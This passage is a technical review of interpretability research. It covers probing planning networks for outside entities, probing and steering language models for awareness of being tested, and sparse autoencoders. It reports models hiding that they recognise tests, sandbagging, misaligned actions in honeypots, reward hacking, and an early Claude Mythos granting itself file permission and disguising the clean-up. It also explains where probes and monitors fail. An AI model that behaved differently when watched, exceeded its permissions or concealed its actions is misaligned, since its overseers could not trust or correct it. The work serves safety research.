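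Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. The two servers may round numbers slightly differently, and over millions of training steps this could leave the two groups of networks with different weights. A probe could then be used to predict which server trained a network, even though nothing in the network represented a server.

For the picker, comparing twin planners is more promising. The company trains one planner on the real logs and a second on a copy with the shelves' return times shuffled across days, so that the slow picker leaves no pattern. Both start from the same random weights. The engineer fits a separate probe to each planner, using the same real problems, and compares the scores. Each probe is used only on its own network, so the two networks don't need matching coordinates. The second planner is also a much better baseline than a randomised network because it has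 learned to schedule, and so presumably represents late shelves as the first does.

Using twins requires a second training run, and someone has to know what to remove. Any trace of the picker that the shuffling misses will reach both twins, so comparing them won't reveal it. Twins also solve the problem only for facts that vary between test problems. The server doesn't vary, so the engineer would again have one label per network, and only two networks.

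### What probes recover inside planners

The successful probes of planners have looked for things that change within the task, which provides plenty of contrasting examples. Sokoban is the cleanest case because the networks learned only from the game. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban network that receives the board as symbols and has no built-in model of what its moves will do. For each square, they probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both depend on the agent's future moves, so they got the labels by having the agent play each level to the end.

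Each probe read only the 32 activations at its own square and had 160 weights, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. It did far better than the same kind of probe on the raw board. When the researchers also gave the probes data from the eight neighbouring squares, the raw-board probes improved a lot, but the activation probes hardly improved. This suggests that the network had already brought the relevant information together at each square.

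To test whether the agent used these representations, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probe's weights to the activations to steer the agent towards the long one. At the third layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors of similar size. The random-vector results for the agent's route had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so an engineer who tried only one random vector could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

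In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) examined a similar network on much harder levels. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100, and their probe for the agent's directions scored 72.3. Steering with the box probe changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, but steering with the agent probe did so in only 7.1%. The network may plan mainly in terms of boxes and work out the agent's steps from those. If so, a probe could read the agent's route from a representation that doesn't drive its behaviour. Similarly, a probe could find information about an outside entity, such as the planner's manager, that the planner doesn't act on.

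The two groups also disagree about how the network plans. Bush and colleagues saw it drop infeasible routes and concluded that it evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues probed for the value of each plan, didn't find it, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't compare several plans before choosing one. Neither study settles this, since the probe could also have failed because the network evaluates plans in terms the researchers didn't label.

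In driving policies, when a probe is applied can matter as much as what it targets. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed three policies that had learned from recordings of real traffic, one of them by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The probes predicted where surrounding cars would be one to four seconds later, and the researchers subtracted the score of a probe on the raw input. The policies added information about other cars beyond what a probe could recover from that input. Before collisions, however, the signal for the area near the policy's own car became strong mainly in the last second, too late to brake or swerve. An average over ordinary traffic would have hidden this. Similarly, if a warehouse planner represented its manager only when a schedule was about to be rejected, a probe on ordinary schedules could miss that representation.

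Jeon and colleagues also altered the representation of another car in three policies. The policy's own planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases for the first, 37 of 58 for the second and 40 of 64 for the third. They measured the path with a second probe instead of letting the policy drive, so this is weaker evidence that the policies use the representation than the Sokoban results provide for their planner.

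Among language models, the closest match to a planner with a supplied world model is the fine-tuned Gemma 2, though it also has the outside knowledge from its original training. Linear probes for whether an action was valid reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 from the middle layers onwards. Probes for the state of the world were less consistent. In a block-stacking domain, a probe detected perfectly whether the robot arm was empty but did poorly on which block was on top of which. Emami and colleagues point out that the arm is empty about half the time, which gives the probe balanced examples, so some of the low scores may reflect the data rather than the model.

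In the same study, models trained on optimal plans reached the goal almost every time, but the probabilities they gave to possible next actions ranked all the valid ones above all the invalid ones in only about 9% of plans. The probes could still separate valid from invalid actions almost perfectly, so a purely behavioural test would have missed most of this knowledge.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to navigate grid mazes described in text. They tried to decode the whole map from activations just before the model began its written reasoning. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units, identified about 70% of cells correctly, and a linear probe identified 39.1%. The decoded maps were blurry, with the agent and the goal spread over several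 neighbouring cells, but they partly explained the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been optimal on the decoded map.

The comparison doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. Their probes take the activations and a cell's coordinates as input and predict what is in that cell. A linear probe adds a term for the activations to a term for the coordinates, so the difference between its raw scores for two cells is the same for every maze. It could hardly have located the agent, however the model encoded the position. Training a separate linear probe for each cell, as Karvonen did to decode the chess board, would be a fairer test.

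Arghal and colleagues also found that the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before the written reasoning to 60% after it, so a probe's result depends on when it is applied. In another test, when two routes were equally short and one had a key on it that opened nothing, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, outside knowledge influenced the planner, although they inferred this from behaviour and didn't probe for it.

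There is also evidence that language models drop information they don't need. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, gave models a row of containers and asked them to move objects around until the contents matched a target. They then probed for descriptions of the world at several levels of detail. The most detailed keeps the location of every object, which is enough to predict the result of any action. A coarser one keeps only what is needed to work out how good each action is, and the coarsest keeps just enough to choose the next action. (They note that in Othello these levels nearly coincide, so decoding the board doesn't show which one a network has learned.)

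Models that did the task well, such as a fine-tuned Llama 2 that succeeded 88% of the time, mainly kept the coarser descriptions. Which object to handle next was easier to decode than where everything was. This is mildly encouraging for confinement, because a planner that discards unneeded parts of its supplied world model might also not represent its server. But Li and colleagues read the activations at the last token, and the full description of the containers was still in the prompt, where the model could look it up. Information missing from those activations may therefore have been available elsewhere in the model.

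### The closest results to an outside entity

Nobody appears to have probed a game-playing or simulator-trained planner for its operators, hardware or training, but two lines of work come close.

Karvonen's chess network is one example. A player's rating is a fact about a real person, so it lies outside any world model that contains only the board and the rules. The network was not given ratings. It learned to estimate skill because it had to predict the next character of the game record, and strong and weak players make different moves. This is the order-log route with chess players in place of pickers, although the network was trained to predict moves, not to plan.

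The network can also use its estimate of the players' skill. Karvonen averaged the activations separately over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and used the difference as a "skill vector". In games that began with 20 random moves, the larger network beat the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program, 16.7% of the time. Adding the vector to the activations raised the win rate to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 5.9%. One possible explanation is that the network inferred from the random opening that the players were weak, and imitated them. A network with the same architecture trained on randomly generated legal games would be a good control, since those games have no players whose skill it could learn.

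The other line of work concerns robots that learn from a mixture of simulated and real examples. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) trained policies to push an object across a surface, and simple probes on their activations accurately classified inputs as simulated or real. These policies aren't confined, since they receive real camera images, and the difference may be easy to see in those images. But the information is also useful for choosing actions, because the physics differs between the two environments and so the right action differs too. When the researchers removed the visual differences between the environments, success rates fell.

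*A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) found the same kind of information with a small nonlinear probe. It also tried to remove that information by adding a penalty that pushed the simulated and real representations together, but this made the policies perform worse. A warehouse company that trained its planner on both simulated problems and real shifts could face the same trade-off. If the real shifts have delays that the simulated problems lack, a planner that can tell them apart will write better schedules.

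## Do language models represent that they are being tested?

A chess network can detect the skill of players it has no other data on, but chess games contain little information about the people who run the network. Language models are a closer case. Researchers test a model before its release, ordinary people use it afterwards, and a prompt rarely states which is happening. Evaluation awareness, one part of situational awareness, is a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it in earnest. The person running the test is also outside almost any planner's supplied world model.

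Whether a model is being tested varies from one prompt to the next, unlike the server in the warehouse, so researchers can fit probes for it. It has become the most studied outside entity. All the evidence comes from general language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about AI testing.

### Where the labels come from

Most of the probing work takes its labels from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine, Chughtai and colleagues released in 2024 to measure what language models know about themselves and their circumstances. The relevant part is the oversight subset, which Manek (2026) describes in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. It has 400 items, 200 labeled "evaluation" and 200 labeled "deployment", meaning ordinary use. One item simply asks for a lecture about the Critical Path Method, a technique for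 scheduling projects.

The labels mark the type of prompt, not whether the model is actually being tested. All 400 items are tests when a researcher runs them through a model. If the model always represented its true situation, it would represent every item as a test, and a probe for that representation could not separate the items. A high score on this dataset therefore means that the activations distinguish prompts that look like tests from prompts that look like ordinary use.

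### A probe for tests in Llama

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. They built six training sets of contrasting examples. In the simplest, a user asks the model whether it is aware of being evaluated, and the two versions of the conversation differ only in the answer, yes or no. They balanced the answers between options A and B so that the letter wouldn't predict the label. They built a difference-of-means probe for each training set at each layer, 480 in all.

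For each training set, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on the oversight subset. The six selected probes scored between 0.642 and 0.829. Choosing the layer and reporting the score on the same items inflates the results, but only slightly, since with this many items the best of 80 uninformative probes would reach roughly 0.57 by chance. The highest-scoring probe was trained on examples from the same dataset as the test items, so the probe trained on simple yes-or-no questions is more convincing. It scored 0.816 at layer 23, compared with 0.517 for a random direction at the same layer, 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length, and 0.598 for one that counted special characters.

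This probe also transferred best to other data, where it had to separate benchmarks such as TruthfulQA from real requests such as those in WildChat, a collection of the public's conversations with ChatGPT. Nguyen and colleagues then applied it to four datasets for studying deception. It classified 100% of the insider trading prompts as tests, along with 94.2% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) prompts, 80.6% of the role-playing prompts and 37.0% of the prompts in a set about lying. They concluded that many safety tests may already look artificial to models. However, the probe also mistook some real requests that resembled maths benchmark questions for tests, so it may have been partly detecting the style of a benchmark.

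Steering with the probe had little effect. The researchers instructed the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, and a sentence about deployment at the end of the prompt recovered 83%. The probe's small effect is weak evidence that the representation has no influence, because the model was underperforming on instruction and didn't need to work out whether it was being tested.

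### Does the signal grow with size?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same yes-or-no probe to 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. They reported a power law, which here means roughly

|AUROC − 0.5| ≈ c · Nᵏ

where N is the number of parameters and c and k are constants. If this held, developers could forecast how strong the signal would be in a model they had not yet built.

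There are several reasons to doubt the law. Its left-hand side can't exceed 0.5, so the law must fail at some size. It also treats an AUROC of 0.3 the same as one of 0.7, so a probe that points the wrong way still adds to a model's "awareness". Two of the four families in the main analysis contributed only two sizes each, and one contributed a single model. Chaudhary and colleagues left out Alibaba's Qwen models, whose signal did not grow with size, because they suspected those models had seen benchmark data in training. Google's largest Gemma model was an outlier. Replacing one model's standard chat template (the markup that separates the user's words from the model's) substantially lowered its score.

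Manek looked for the same pattern within two families, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, and found it in neither. Among six Qwen 2.5 models, the AUROC rose from 0.711 to 0.792 between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion, and was 0.730 at 32 billion. Among three Gemma 2 models, it fell from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586. Two checks found no sign of memorised test items in either family.

The highest score in Manek's study, 0.873, came from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. When Manek asked this model directly whether each item came from a test or from ordinary use, 50.8% of its usable answers were right, which is about chance. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 37 models, and its best result with this kind of probe, 0.860, also came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The probe is probably picking up some property of the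 prompts that the small model happens to store in a convenient form, since it seems unlikely that such a small model can recognize tests better than models thirty times its size.

### Activations, words and steering in six models

A probe score is easier to interpret alongside what the model writes and what happens when researchers change its activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured all three in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters: two sizes each of Qwen3 and Olmo3, plus Gemma4-31B and Nemotron3-49B.

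The researchers built their difference-of-means probe from just 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one had a framing such as "You are talking to a real user:" and the other had one such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The researchers read the activations at the last token and tested whether the resulting direction separated WildChat requests from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark. They used 100 of each and repeated the test with ten different samples.

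Every model had at least one layer where the AUROC was above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5. Several other layers scored below chance, especially in the Olmo models, and in Nemotron only the earliest layers worked. When the researchers averaged over all the tokens, Nemotron's middle layers did separate the two groups, but with an AUROC of about 0.3. The direction that marked two other benchmarks as tests therefore pointed the opposite way for MASK, which shouldn't happen if it represents "I am being tested".

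Heidari and colleagues had each model respond three times to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored the responses for awareness of being tested, from 0 (no sign of it) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it thinks someone is testing it). At least 93.9% of each model's responses got a 0. The rank correlation between the probe score and GPT-5.4's score stayed below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer. In four of the six models, the probe's best correlation was lower than the best one for random directions.

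Even a good probe might correlate weakly with the text here, because nearly all the text scores were zero and all 1,000 prompts were tests. The probe could only rank some tests as more test-like than others. Still, on these prompts, nobody could have worked out the models' probe scores from what the models wrote.

The text score also depends on its instructions. A second version, with looser wording and a scale from 0 to 100, gave positive scores to 57–67% of responses from Olmo models with later training, compared with 3–6% for the first version. In most of the disagreements the researchers read, the model was reasoning about a role it had to play and didn't mention a test, so the stricter first version seems more accurate.

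The steering experiments covered only the Qwen and Olmo models. Pushing the activations at a single layer towards "evaluation" raised the average text score by up to about 0.2 for Olmo3-32B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 1.5 for Qwen3-8B. Results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and some settings produced empty responses. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes. But it came from sentences about an AI evaluator, and pushing a model towards a topic tends to make it talk about that topic. The steering results therefore don't show that the unsteered model believed anything about the conversation it was in.

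The Olmo models also show when the signal appears, because their developers published versions from several stages of training. The base versions, trained only to predict text, already separated the two kinds of prompt. The separation improved after fine-tuning on example answers, and the direction hardly changed after that. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was at least 0.998 between any two later versions, compared with 0.72 between the base version and the later ones for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. Much of the representation therefore seems to come from learning to predict human text, before any training to answer questions or follow instructions.

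### Are the probes only detecting the format of a benchmark?

Benchmark questions tend to have a recognisable layout, such as four options marked A to D, while real requests are looser. A probe could therefore tell them apart by format alone, without detecting anything about testing. In the ICLR paper *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the effects of purpose and format by varying them independently.

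The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four groups of prompts. The first group contained ordinary benchmark questions, and the second contained real requests to ChatGPT, matched in length. For the third, a language model rewrote real requests as benchmark questions. The fourth contained opening lines from a dataset of dialogues, as a stand-in for tests in a casual format. Devbunova trained one probe on the first two groups, where every test has a benchmark format and every real request has a casual one, and another probe on all four. The table gives the share of each group that each probe classified as tests.

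| Prompts | Probe trained on two groups | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Real requests, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Tests, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The only useful cue the first probe had learned was the layout. Rewriting real requests in a formal, academic tone without the layout had almost no effect on the probe, so it was not responding to writing style.

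This criticism applies most directly to probes trained on benchmark questions and chat. Nguyen, Chaudhary, Heidari and their respective colleagues trained their main probes on pairs with the same format, so format can't explain the directions they found. It could still explain part of their scores, because they tested those directions on prompts that differ in format as well as purpose. This makes the 100% result for insider trading and Heidari and colleagues' comparison of MASK with WildChat especially hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues' baselines partly counter the criticism on the oversight subset, where length and special characters alone gave scores of no more than 0.6.

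The second probe in Devbunova's experiment suggests a more general but partial reply, that the activations contain information about purpose as well as format, and a probe trained on a balanced dataset can recover it.

The prompts used to evaluate the probe came from the same sources as its training prompts, so the probe may have learned to recognise the subject matter of real ChatGPT requests, which remains when the prompts are rewritten. It also failed to identify any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests.

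Nayan and colleagues provide evidence on both sides. They asked models to judge whether conversations came from tests, and the best AUROC was 0.714. On Devbunova's four groups, the best fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well dropped to chance. In a separate experiment, they reworded items from the oversight subset. The accuracy of one Gemma model's answers fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded items it had not trained on, so the information it used survived the rewording. However, this probe was trained on the dataset's labels, so it could use any difference between the two halves, including their topics.

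They also steered a Llama model with 8 billion parameters at three layers at once, which changed its behaviour on three tasks, while random directions had no such effect. On harmful requests, steering changed the success rate of attacks by 7.5 percentage points. The model became safer when they steered it towards "deployment" and less safe when they steered it towards "evaluation", which is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave well only when observed. The direction affects behaviour, but it may not represent the distinction the researchers used to label it.

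### Recognition and silence in Claude models

Stronger models can often tell when they are being tested, and they don't always say so. In the best-known comparison, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for sabotage of safety research. Anthropic published the results in the model's 2026 system card, the report that accompanies a release.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
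|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognised a single test when asked | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked the test out of a pair when asked | 72% | 80% |

For comparisons like this, UK AISI uses simulated coding sessions and records of its own staff working in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The second row counts correct detections but not false alarms, so it exaggerates the improvement if Opus 4.6 is simply more likely to answer "test". Having the model choose between two conversations avoids that problem, and the gain on that measure was much smaller. The choice of measure also affects how models rank, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised more single tests than Opus 4.5 (15%) but did worse on pairs (62%).

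The fall in unprompted mentions also depends on the test. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, saw so much open discussion of testing in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it declined to give a formal assessment. Still, the UK AISI figures show that a model can mention tests less often while getting better at recognising them. A company that searched its planner's reasoning for words like "test" could therefore find fewer matches and wrongly conclude that the planner had become less likely to recognise tests.

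Anthropic looked for this silent awareness with an activation oracle, a version of the model fine-tuned to describe activations in plain English. For each run of a rather contrived blackmail scenario, the researchers applied the oracle to 50 random tokens and counted the run as aware if any description mentioned an evaluation. The share of runs counted as aware was very high. It remained fairly high after they subtracted a "testing" direction from the activations, even though this almost eliminated open mentions of testing. But the counting rule is lenient. If the oracle wrongly mentioned an evaluation for 2% of tokens, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 64% of runs with no awareness.

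Subtracting the same direction led to moderately more misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. Misaligned behaviour stayed near zero in the blackmail scenario and two similar tests. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. Under the second explanation, the direction would also help the model recognise misuse in real conversations.

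Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has newer measurements of unspoken awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that card, the model showed unspoken awareness that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both, while 9.4% were unclear. The internal method therefore clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of the turns where the model mentioned a test (0.3 out of 1.1). Some of the rest may be among the unclear turns, but the method probably misses a good deal.

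In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 also showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading, which it did not always put into words. Digital Applied (2026), a commercial site that summarized the model's system card, puts hidden awareness of grading at about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating the grader. If that figure is right, it is especially relevant to planners, because the grader, as part of the training process, is another entity outside the supplied world model.

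### What carries over to a planner

If the warehouse company uses a language model as its planner, the model will probably already have some representation of tests. The Olmo results suggest that fine-tuning on schedules might leave that representation largely intact, but nobody appears to have checked this in a planner.

The format problem would be severe because a PDDL file looks like a benchmark puzzle whether or not real robots will carry out the plan. A probe like Devbunova's first one might therefore classify every real order list as a test. To avoid this, an engineer could write both real and invented orders as PDDL and as ordinary messages from the manager, and train the probe on all four groups. The invented orders would need realistic timing and quantities, or the probe could use those details to distinguish them from real orders.

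A planner might also treat every PDDL problem as a puzzle from a benchmark. That assumption, like the identity of the server, would not vary between problems, so the engineer would have to find a direction for it using other text, such as Heidari and colleagues' sentences about users and evaluators. But the reversal in Nemotron shows that a threshold set on one kind of prompt can fail on another.

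Very little of this applies to a network trained only on simulated shifts, because its training data contains nothing about evaluators or benchmarks. It might still distinguish the company's acceptance tests from real work, for example because the test orders are spread evenly through the day. A high probe score would then show only that the network represents the pattern of orders. The case would be more worrying if training had scored test problems differently from the rest. Training could then teach the network to recognize which problems were tests, even if it had no concept of a person checking its work.

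## Can sparse autoencoders find outside entities that nobody named in advance?

The warehouse company's engineer could probe for the manager, the server and the slow picker, find nothing, and miss that the planner represents the fire inspector, whose visits stop the robots for an hour every few weeks. A sparse autoencoder might still reveal the inspector, because it doesn't need a list of entities to look for.

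The searches that have found features for testing, training or the self all examined general language models, not planners that learned only from a formal model.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on three of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models and give the standard equations. With h for the activations at one layer, they are

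f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns h into f, a long list of feature strengths. Each feature has its own row of weights in W_enc, which works much like a small linear probe, and σ sets negative results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as ĥ. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and ĥ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant b_dec.

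Training minimises the average over many inputs of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The other part of the loss is the sum of the feature strengths times a constant λ, so training favours reconstructions that use few features. Engineers usually hold the columns of W_dec at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns. He et al. used a variant that penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength. For their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, they trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time.

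For one warehouse state, the output might be "robot 2 is carrying a shelf" at a strength of 3.1, "aisle 4 is blocked" at 1.8, a few dozen weaker features, and zero for every other feature.

### Searching the warehouse planner

The engineer first saves activations from a few million planning states, including nights, holidays, breakdowns and acceptance tests as well as ordinary shifts. After training the autoencoder on these activations, the engineer checks how accurately it reconstructs them. A study by He and colleagues used two measures. The first is the fraction of variance explained, which compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activations. The second is how much performance drops when the reconstructed activations replace the real ones while the network runs.

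Then the engineer lists, for each feature, the states in which it is strongest and some in which it is inactive. One person can't read through thousands of features, so researchers usually ask a language model what the strong examples have in common. The engineer can test a proposed label by asking a language model which new examples fit it, then comparing the answers with the feature's actual strengths. Another clue is how the feature affects the output, such as which words it makes more likely in a language model or which moves it makes more likely in the warehouse planner.

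If the planner is a language model, the engineer can search the feature labels for mentions of users, servers, training and tests. This won't work for a planner that receives only a grid, because the inputs that activate each feature most strongly will all be pictures of robots and shelves. The engineer would have to compare the features with records that the planner never received, such as the staff rota, the server's load and the list of acceptance tests. With 16,000 features, about 800 would match the rota by chance at the usual 5% significance level, so the engineer needs a much stricter threshold and data from new days to repeat the comparison.

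Finally, the engineer steers the planner. Suppose one feature is strong on days when the slow picker works. Subtracting that feature's direction from the activations should change how the planner times its deliveries, while subtracting random features of the same size should not.

Selecting features first can shorten the reading. He et al. looked for refusal features by running a harmful request and a refusal through the model and keeping the features that fired often and strongly on the refusal. This method starts from a named property, so it loses the main advantage of sparse autoencoders over a probe. A search for unexpected entities must start from something less specific, such as a comparison of the same network at two points in training.

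### Are dictionaries better at finding unknowns?

Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the poor results come from tasks where researchers already know the concept they want, and the good results from tasks where they are trying to find the concept.

The main negative result comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). As Peng and colleagues summarise it, the study trained classifiers on activations from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers that used the activations directly, even when examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong. Wu and others ran a similar test with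 500 concepts and a smaller Gemma model, and found four simpler methods that beat the autoencoder. Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted its effort to other work after results like these.

Peng and colleagues point out that the result is unsurprising, because a reconstruction can't contain more information about an input than the activations it came from. Their examples of success are tasks where researchers can't use a probe because they don't know in advance what to look for. In one, a language model writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model started the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme, and interventions confirmed this. In another, researchers used an autoencoder to propose which properties of news headlines attract readers, and more of its proposals passed statistical tests than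 those from other methods.

In both cases, researchers could check a discovery without relying on the dictionary. If a feature suggests that headlines about protest attract readers, someone can label the headlines by hand and count the clicks. An unreliable dictionary does little damage here because such checks catch its mistakes. But when a search finds nothing, there is no discovery to check. The argument therefore supports using a dictionary to find outside entities that a planner represents, but not to conclude that it represents none.

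Probes are still useful for the manager, the server, the training script and the physical warehouse, because an engineer can list these before examining the network. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is most useful for finding entities that nobody listed, such as the fire inspector.

### Features for fakes, fiction and tests

The most detailed published search of this kind is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. Anthropic's researchers trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of the model partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They applied it to an early and a final snapshot and ranked the features by how much their average strength rose between the two. They didn't specify beforehand which features should rise, but they chose the prompts, which included several sets of tests for misaligned behaviour.

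The researchers singled out four of the features that rose most on those tests, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". On the synthetic honeypots, invented scenarios with a tempting opportunity to misbehave, "fake or suspicious content" rose more than any other feature. The researchers measured the honeypots on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about being tested couldn't have caused the rise. Features barely changed on ordinary documents, and on random chat questions the main changes concerned the layout of a conversation.

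None of the four features is labeled "I am being tested". The honeypots were fake and machine-generated, so a feature could fire on those properties without representing anything about the model's situation. The top-ten lists also included features for colons in data files and fragments of words, and a person had to decide which entries mattered. People had also rewritten the automatic labels of all four features.

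Steering gives better evidence that the features matter. The researchers subtracted ten dictionary features, one at a time, as well as four directions built from sentences that contrast real situations with tests or fiction. Six of the ten features, including "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God", came from less systematic searches, some of which started from responses that mentioned a test. The table shows how often the model misbehaved.

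| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, most effective steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the 100 honeypots, most of the directions produced misaligned actions at rates of 1–5% or zero. Ten random features of the same size produced none in roughly 1,000 runs, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the 8–9%. But the researchers chose the steering strength by trial and error, and they couldn't rule out that some directions mix awareness of a test with ethical behaviour. Even with the most effective steering, the final model misbehaved less often on the honeypots than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time.

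On questions asking for the model's opinions, the feature that weakened most between the two snapshots was one for AI self-reflection. Anthropic suggests that post-training made the model less inclined to reflect on itself in its answers. The feature is still in the dictionary, so its weakening doesn't show that the model had lost the representation.

The researchers also searched for differences without a dictionary. They took the scores that the final model gave to each possible next token and exaggerated how these differed from an earlier model's:

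amplified = final + α · (final − earlier)

At α = 1, the model more often mentioned being tested, and did so earlier in its responses. In one example, it called a scenario a test, whereas the ordinary version had treated the scenario as real. A warehouse engineer could exaggerate the difference between twin planners in the same way, though this would reveal only differences that affect their moves.

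Searching by label is riskier. For their sandbagging experiment, Nguyen and colleagues picked 15 features from an existing dictionary by reading the labels. The two labels about testing both concerned technical or software testing. The dictionary features recovered up to 25% of the accuracy that a Llama model lost through sandbagging, but a feature for Japanese emoticons, included as an unrelated control, recovered 21.8%.

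Blind guessing would explain that number. The questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The model scored 15.6% when hiding its knowledge and 58.6% otherwise, so a move to guessing counts as a recovery of (25 − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6), or 21.9%. The emoticon feature may just have disrupted the model enough that it stopped avoiding the right answers. The best feature brought accuracy to about 26.4%, which on 1,000 questions is only about one standard error above guessing. Most of the top-ranked features were related to deception, testing or multiple-choice answers, but Nguyen and colleagues say that steering may only have added targeted noise. These results are weak evidence, at best, that the model represented the test.

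### From dictionaries to descriptions

Anthropic also used dictionary features to assess Claude Opus 4.6 and to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, from a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, describes an automated pipeline that regularly sampled post-training transcripts and used features for reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means), deception, distress and evaluation awareness. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, the pipeline flagged transcripts where a feature reached the 99th percentile of its strength. The flagged transcripts included episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. If the percentile was calculated from the same transcripts, though, the pipeline would flag about one in a hundred whatever they contained, so the number of flags would not show how common a problem is.

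Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an episode in which an early version of Claude Mythos gave itself permission to edit a file and then disguised the clean-up as routine. Representations labeled "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active. Concealment means hiding something from someone, so the model may also have represented an observer, but the labels don't show whether it did or who the observer was.

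More recently, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported results from a natural language autoencoder, which generates an explanation in ordinary English of the activations at one token. An investigator built on Claude applied it to transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early snapshot. In one, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. Neither the prompts nor the model's outputs mentioned graders, but the autoencoder described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example".

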